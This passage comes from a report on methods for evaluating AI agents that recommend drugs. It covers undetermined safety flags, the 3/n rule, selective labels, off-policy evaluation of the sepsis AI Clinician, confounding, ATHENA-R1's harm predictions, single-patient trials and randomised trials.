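The choice affects both usual measures. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous prescriptions that the software flags, and specificity is the share of safe prescriptions that it does not flag. Suppose the software checks 200 prescriptions and flags 60. Reviewers confirm 30 flags, reject 18 and cannot decide on 12. Among the 140 unflagged prescriptions, they find 10 dangerous ones.

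| Undetermined flags | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as false alarms | 30/40 = 0.75 | 130/160 = 0.81 |
| Counted as true | 42/52 = 0.81 | 130/148 = 0.88 |
| Excluded | 30/40 = 0.75 | 130/148 = 0.88 |

Counting the 12 flags as true improves both sensitivity and specificity, so a developer has a reason to prefer it. Excluding them gives two values that cannot both be true of the full 200 prescriptions, because a sensitivity of 0.75 requires all 12 flags to be false alarms and a specificity of 0.88 requires all 12 to be true. The evaluator should report the first two rows as a range.

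Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether some unflagged prescriptions are dangerous. If they could not rule out danger in 8 of the 130 they considered safe, sensitivity could be as low as 30/48, or 0.63.

Past experience doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many undetermined flags are true. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of interaction warnings that doctors were right to override ranged from 0% to 95%.

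### What to do with an unconfirmed flag

The evaluator should first count undetermined flags separately, so that they don't change the agent's score unnoticed. Reviewers can then rank them by how much harm the patient would suffer if each were right. A possible bone marrow failure comes before a possible stomach upset, even if the stomach upset is more likely. For the most serious flags, doctors should hold off on the drug until they know whether the flag is right, unless the delay is more dangerous than the drug.

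One missing fact would often resolve the flag. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 289 cases in which doctors overrode a warning about kidney function. The researchers considered 85 of the overrides (29%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was fluctuating. A repeat blood test would distinguish such a patient from one with lasting kidney damage. If no test can resolve the flag, reviewers can send it to a specialist in the disease or the drug.

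Each flag also needs a person responsible for it and a date for its next review, based on how soon harm could occur. Reviewers might wait months for new research before revisiting a flag about an untested use of an old drug, but they must revisit a flag about bone marrow failure within a few days.

Missing information should never count as evidence that a safety flag was right or wrong. A warning that a doctor ignores is not necessarily a false alarm, since Slight and colleagues judged 32% of the overrides they examined inappropriate. A record that lists no side effects also doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug. Doctors in that study gave "patient has already tolerated combination" as their reason for 78 overrides, but in 15 of these the patient had not taken the newer drug long enough to tell. If the review date passes without new information, the flag remains undetermined.

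### Why no severe errors in 100 cases proves little

Suppose reviewers check an agent's plans for 100 patients and find no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence is about 3% for these 100 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this 3/*n* rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

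| Cases with no severe error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A severe error rate of 3% would be unacceptable for most drugs, but a study of 100 patients could find no severe errors even if the true rate were that high. In one part of IatroBench, 2 of Llama 4's 90 responses received the worst possible score for commission harm. Someone who read 30 of those responses at random would have had a 44% chance of seeing neither.

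The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice only half, the limit for 100 cases doubles to 6%. The limit is also about 6% if reviewers confirm no errors but leave two severe flags undetermined and both turn out to be real. Repeated answers about the same patient add little information, so ten answers for each of ten patients do not count as 100 cases.

Human supervision makes a count of zero harder to interpret. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports "zero safety stops" when an AI called AMIE interviewed patients at a primary care clinic while people watched in real time. This is encouraging for supervised interviews, but AMIE took histories and suggested diagnoses, so the result provides little evidence about the safety of an agent that recommends drugs without supervision.

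For a rare disease, there may not be 3,000 patients to study. An evaluator can combine cases from several diseases to test for errors that do not depend on the disease, such as missed allergies and doses too high for the patient's kidneys. But if a drug is dangerous only in one disease, and 40 patients with that disease have received it without severe harm, the true rate of harm that severe could still be more than 7%.

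## Can patient outcomes show whether an unlisted drug was right?

A drug can pass every safety check and still do nothing for the patient. Patient outcomes could show whether it works, but hospital records contain outcomes only for the drugs that doctors gave. If an agent proposed a different drug, nobody knows how the patient would have done on it.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

A patient's outcome on one drug doesn't show whether the agent was right to recommend another. Suppose the heart failure patient in the earlier example takes metoprolol, which is on the reference list, but the agent had recommended carvedilol. If the patient improves, carvedilol might have worked just as well. If the patient gets worse, carvedilol might have helped, made no difference or done more damage.

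Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper on bail decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that made small loans. The company knew whether its borrowers had repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. It could therefore check an AI that was stricter than its loan officers, but not one that was more generous. The problem is worse with drugs, because whenever the AI recommends a different drug from the one the patient took, the outcome of its choice is unknown. A refused applicant can't default, but a patient who takes a different drug could do better or worse.

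For example, an agent might choose the same drug as the doctors for 60 of 100 patients, 45 of whom recover. Of the other 40, 25 recover on the doctors' drug, so the doctors' recovery rate is 70%. The agent's rate could be anywhere from 45%, if none of those 40 would have recovered on its choices, to 85%, if all of them would have. More patients would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of patients on whom the agent and the doctors disagree.

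### Comparing patients who took different drugs

If other doctors gave the unlisted drug to similar patients, an evaluator can compare those patients' outcomes with the outcomes of similar patients who did not get it. The table shows invented results for 200 patients.

| Illness | Recovered on the listed drug | Recovered on the unlisted drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
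| Severe | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All patients | 80 of 100 (80%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

The unlisted drug did better among both the mildly and the severely ill. It looks much worse overall only because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. This distortion is called confounding, and the evaluator can correct for it here because the records include severity of illness.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow a single estimate instead of a range. For drugs, the first is that the records include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Doctors often act on things they never write down, such as how ill a patient looks. The second, overlap, is that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either drug. If no severely ill patient had taken the unlisted drug, the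 table would have an empty cell, and a statistical model could fill it only by extrapolating from mildly ill patients. An old drug that nobody has tried for a rare disease has no patient outcomes to compare.

### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, and off-policy evaluation extends the comparison to the whole series. A policy is a rule for choosing treatments, and the method estimates how patients would do under a new policy from records of patients treated under an old one. The usual version gives each patient a weight:

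weight = the product, over all decisions, of (chance that the agent would choose the recorded treatment ÷ chance that doctors would choose it)

Suppose a patient's doctors made two treatment choices that doctors make 50% and 20% of the time. If the agent would certainly have made the same choices, the patient's weight is (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 10. If the agent would never have made one of them, the weight is zero. The agent's estimated result is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

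The best-known test of this approach concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned from intensive-care records. Every four hours, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations, aiming to keep the patient alive for 90 days. Its best policy scored higher than the doctors' policy in off-policy evaluation.

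Three of the system's developers also helped write *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which warns about such results. The researchers trained a similar system on sepsis patients and tested it on 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients from start to finish.

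Few patients match because their doctors must choose the agent's treatment at every decision. If doctors chose it half the time, independently at each step, they would match the agent through 13 decisions for only one patient in 8,192.

A terrible policy can look good because of which patients remain in the evaluation. With one of the weighting methods, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy. The only patients who matched it were those doctors had left untreated, which doctors do when patients are not very ill.

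Lower death rates among patients whose doses matched the AI's recommendations do not show that the AI was right. Some researchers had plotted deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the AI recommended, and found that deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. Gottesman and colleagues got much the same curve from a policy that picked doses at random and from one that never treated anybody. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and die most often, so patients whose doses are far from almost any recommendation tend to be the sickest.

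Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that giving no drugs had also outscored the doctors in most runs of the original study. They argued that the evaluation barely counted hard cases in which the AI and the doctors differed. Their own version of the AI recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

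Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both treatments, and that one patient is weak evidence. Their own system gave more vasopressors than doctors did, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had made the choice it recommended. These are fair answers to the charge that the system was reckless, but they don't solve the problem of matching, because a long run of choices that only 5% of doctors make is extremely rare. The developers themselves wrote that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, and that the system needed prospective testing before clinical use.

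### Newer methods with the same gap

Recent studies combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed doses and a second model chose among them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system scored 0.214 higher than the doctors, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300.

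The interval is less reassuring than it looks because the weights were so uneven that the 500 test patients carried as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones. A single patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the outcome model, with very little real evidence to correct it, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting that model. The system's score of 0.881 is also hard to believe. If patients stayed in intensive care as long as before, it would imply a death rate of about 2%, but 15.2% of these patients died. Pei and colleagues state that their figures are not measured treatment effects or changes in mortality.

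A large number of patients doesn't remove confounding either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. An AI policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 on a scale where one grade of disability counts for about 0.17. This gain was small but statistically significant (p = 0.0002), and it passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders.

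But disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and counted only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After a similar adjustment to an early measure of deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). The adjustment may have removed about a quarter of any real benefit, but the gain would still be much smaller than the original with that added back.

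Gottesman and colleagues wrote that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried", and recommended evaluating only treatments that doctors have used often enough in similar patients. That is sensible for sepsis, but it excludes the unlisted drugs for which an evaluator most needs evidence.

### ATHENA-R1's predictions of harm

Health records are more useful for checking whether a widely used drug causes a particular harm. Gao and colleagues had rare-disease experts rate ATHENA-R1's answers, and also tested its side-effect predictions using the records of 5.4 million patients of Clalit Health Services in Israel.

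The researchers gave the agent combinations of a disease, a second illness and a drug, and asked which harms each combination might cause. They discarded harms that the agent also predicted from the disease, the second illness or the drug alone. A clinician and a language model then compared the remaining harms with published evidence, and the researchers prioritized harms with little or no previous support. The table shows the six predictions they reported.

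| Patients | Drug | Predicted harm | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and gout | Beta-blocker | Acute kidney failure | 1.84 (1.69–2.00) |
| High blood pressure and gout | Beta-blocker | High potassium | 1.78 (1.59–2.00) |
| Diabetes and ischaemic heart disease | DPP-4 inhibitor (diabetes drug) | Liver cancer | 1.48 (1.17–1.88) |
| High blood pressure and gout | Diuretic | Squamous cell carcinoma | 1.08 (0.66–1.78) |
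| High blood lipids and an underactive thyroid | Statin | Liver failure | 1.04 (0.68–1.58) |
| Diabetes and chronic kidney disease | Metformin | Respiratory failure | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference in risk. If 2% of comparable patients would otherwise have acute kidney failure, an odds ratio of 1.84 would raise that to about 3.6%.

Two of the three results without a significant increase, those for carcinoma and liver failure, are inconclusive. Their intervals are so wide that the drugs could raise the odds by more than half or lower them by about a third. The interval for metformin is narrow, so that result is evidence against the prediction, at least against any large increase.

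The adjustment mattered a lot. Before adjustment, all six harms were most common in the group with both illnesses and the drug, including respiratory failure among patients on metformin. People with two illnesses and a prescription tend to be older and sicker, so nearly any harm will look more common among them.

Gao and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, socioeconomic status and use of outpatient care, but not fully for disease severity. They say earlier kidney function probably still confounds the beta-blocker result, because it affects both the choice of drug and the risk of kidney failure. Failing kidneys also raise potassium, so the potassium result is not independent support for the beta-blocker result.

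The same analysis detected known effects, such as high potassium from ACE inhibitors in kidney disease (odds ratio 1.59), and found no increase in conditions unrelated to the drugs. These results make a general fault in the method less likely, but they can't rule out confounding by kidney disease, which would distort a result about kidney failure without affecting an unrelated condition. Gao and colleagues present the analyses as support for hypotheses rather than proof that the drugs caused harm.

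These analyses test risk predictions, not treatment recommendations. A beta-blocker could raise the risk of kidney failure and still be the best drug for a patient who has just had a heart attack. To test a recommendation, researchers would have to find patients for whom ATHENA-R1 preferred one drug to a realistic alternative, then compare the benefits and harms between those who took the preferred drug and those who took the alternative.

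### Off-label prescribing as evidence

Another approach is to check whether doctors already use a drug in the way an AI predicts. Huang, Chandak and colleagues did this for TxGNN in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024). TxGNN ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which had no approved drug in the model's data. It learned from a network of known links between drugs, genes and diseases. It ranks drugs for a disease rather than for a particular patient, so it is not a treatment agent.

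Many of the model's new predictions matched off-label prescriptions in a large American health system. For a given disease, doctors prescribed its top-ranked drugs, or drugs of the same class, significantly more often than random drugs, according to Bio-IT World's *AI Points to Drug Repurposing Opportunities for Diseases Without Cures* (2024).

This is some evidence that the predictions were sensible, but randomly chosen drugs are a weak comparison. Doctors also read much of the research that TxGNN learned from, so the same mistaken idea could have influenced both its predictions and their prescriptions. And if the records don't link prescriptions to diagnoses, a drug taken for another illness that often accompanies the disease can look like off-label use.

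A prescription shows that a doctor expected a drug to help, not that it did. In the 1980s, many doctors gave flecainide or encainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, until a randomised trial found that the drugs increased deaths. A lack of off-label prescriptions isn't evidence against a drug either, because doctors may never have thought of using it. The health-record analyses for ATHENA-R1, which two of TxGNN's developers later worked on, are an advance because they measure what happened to patients.

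### Trials in a single patient

For some rare diseases, doctors can test an unlisted drug on the patient who needs it. In a single-patient crossover trial, the patient takes two treatments, such as the drug and a placebo, one after the other, and repeats the pair several times. The order within each pair is random, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows it. The patient waits for each treatment to wear off before starting the next. If the drug has no effect, the patient has a one-in-two chance of doing better on it than on the placebo in each pair, so the chance of doing better on it in five pairs out of five is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

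Single-patient trials work best for a stable, long-lasting illness whose symptoms respond quickly to a drug and return when the patient stops taking it. One example is non-dystrophic myotonia, a group of rare inherited disorders that make muscles stiff. In a 2018 *JAMA* paper, Stunnenberg and colleagues combined single-patient trials of mexiletine, originally a heart drug, and found that it reduced the stiffness. An evaluator can use the same design to compare an unlisted drug with a listed one and learn whether the unlisted drug was right for that patient.

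Testing drugs one after another in the same patient doesn't work for many diseases and treatments. A patient with sepsis may die before the second period. If a disease steadily gets worse, the later periods will look worse whichever drug the patient takes. The effects of a cure or a gene therapy last into later periods, so those periods can't be used to test another drug. A drug meant to prevent a stroke may have no visible effect for years.

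Drugs that act slowly are also hard to test this way. The woman with the rare inflammatory disease in the earlier example might need 12 weeks to tell whether methotrexate was helping. Three pairs of periods would take 72 weeks, not counting the breaks, and a useless drug would still look better in all three pairs by chance one time in eight. Even if the trial showed a clear benefit, it would be too small to detect rare side effects.

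### Trials of doctors who use AI

Randomised trials remove confounding, but trials of medical AI usually randomise access to the system rather than the drugs it recommends. D'Amour, using work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that comparing doctors with and without AI gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two. The comparison gives only a range for how the AI would perform alone, because nobody sees the results of advice that doctors rejected.

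Few such studies concern prescribing. Normand and colleagues cite a review of AI for medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. They also describe a 2025 trial by Korom and colleagues of 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose records software included a GPT-4o system that warned them of possible mistakes made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it. The researchers detected no case of the AI's advice causing harm, but patients' own reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the two groups.

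This is good evidence that the system helped clinicians avoid errors. It doesn't show whether any particular drug the system favoured was right, because the result averages over all its warnings, including those that clinicians ignored. Useful advice can also fail to produce a clear difference in outcomes. Suppose an AI changes the treatment of 5% of patients and raises those patients' recovery rate from 60% to 80%. The overall rate rises only from 60% to 61%, and a trial would need more than 37,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that.

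Other recent studies measure doctors' decisions rather than patients' outcomes. The 2026 NOHARM study scored physicians' written plans against its catalogue. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose from a grid of sepsis treatments that experts had rated for quality, so the standard was again expert opinion. The analysis separates choices the AI mentioned, choices next to them on the grid, and all others. This distinction is useful because advice may lead a doctor to a treatment the AI never suggested, and it would be wrong to credit or blame the AI's drug for the result.

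A trial can judge the drugs more directly by enrolling only patients for whom the doctor and the agent disagree. Reviewers would first exclude any dangerous option, and researchers would then randomly assign each patient to the doctor's choice or the agent's. If the recovery rates were again 60% and 80%, the trial would need only about 80 patients in each group.

If the agent recommended a different drug for each patient, the trial would measure only the average effect of its recommendations, so some of the drugs could be harmful even if most were better than the doctors' choices. To judge one unlisted drug, the trial would have to compare the same two options in patients with the same disease. For many rare diseases, there are not 160 such patients to enrol.
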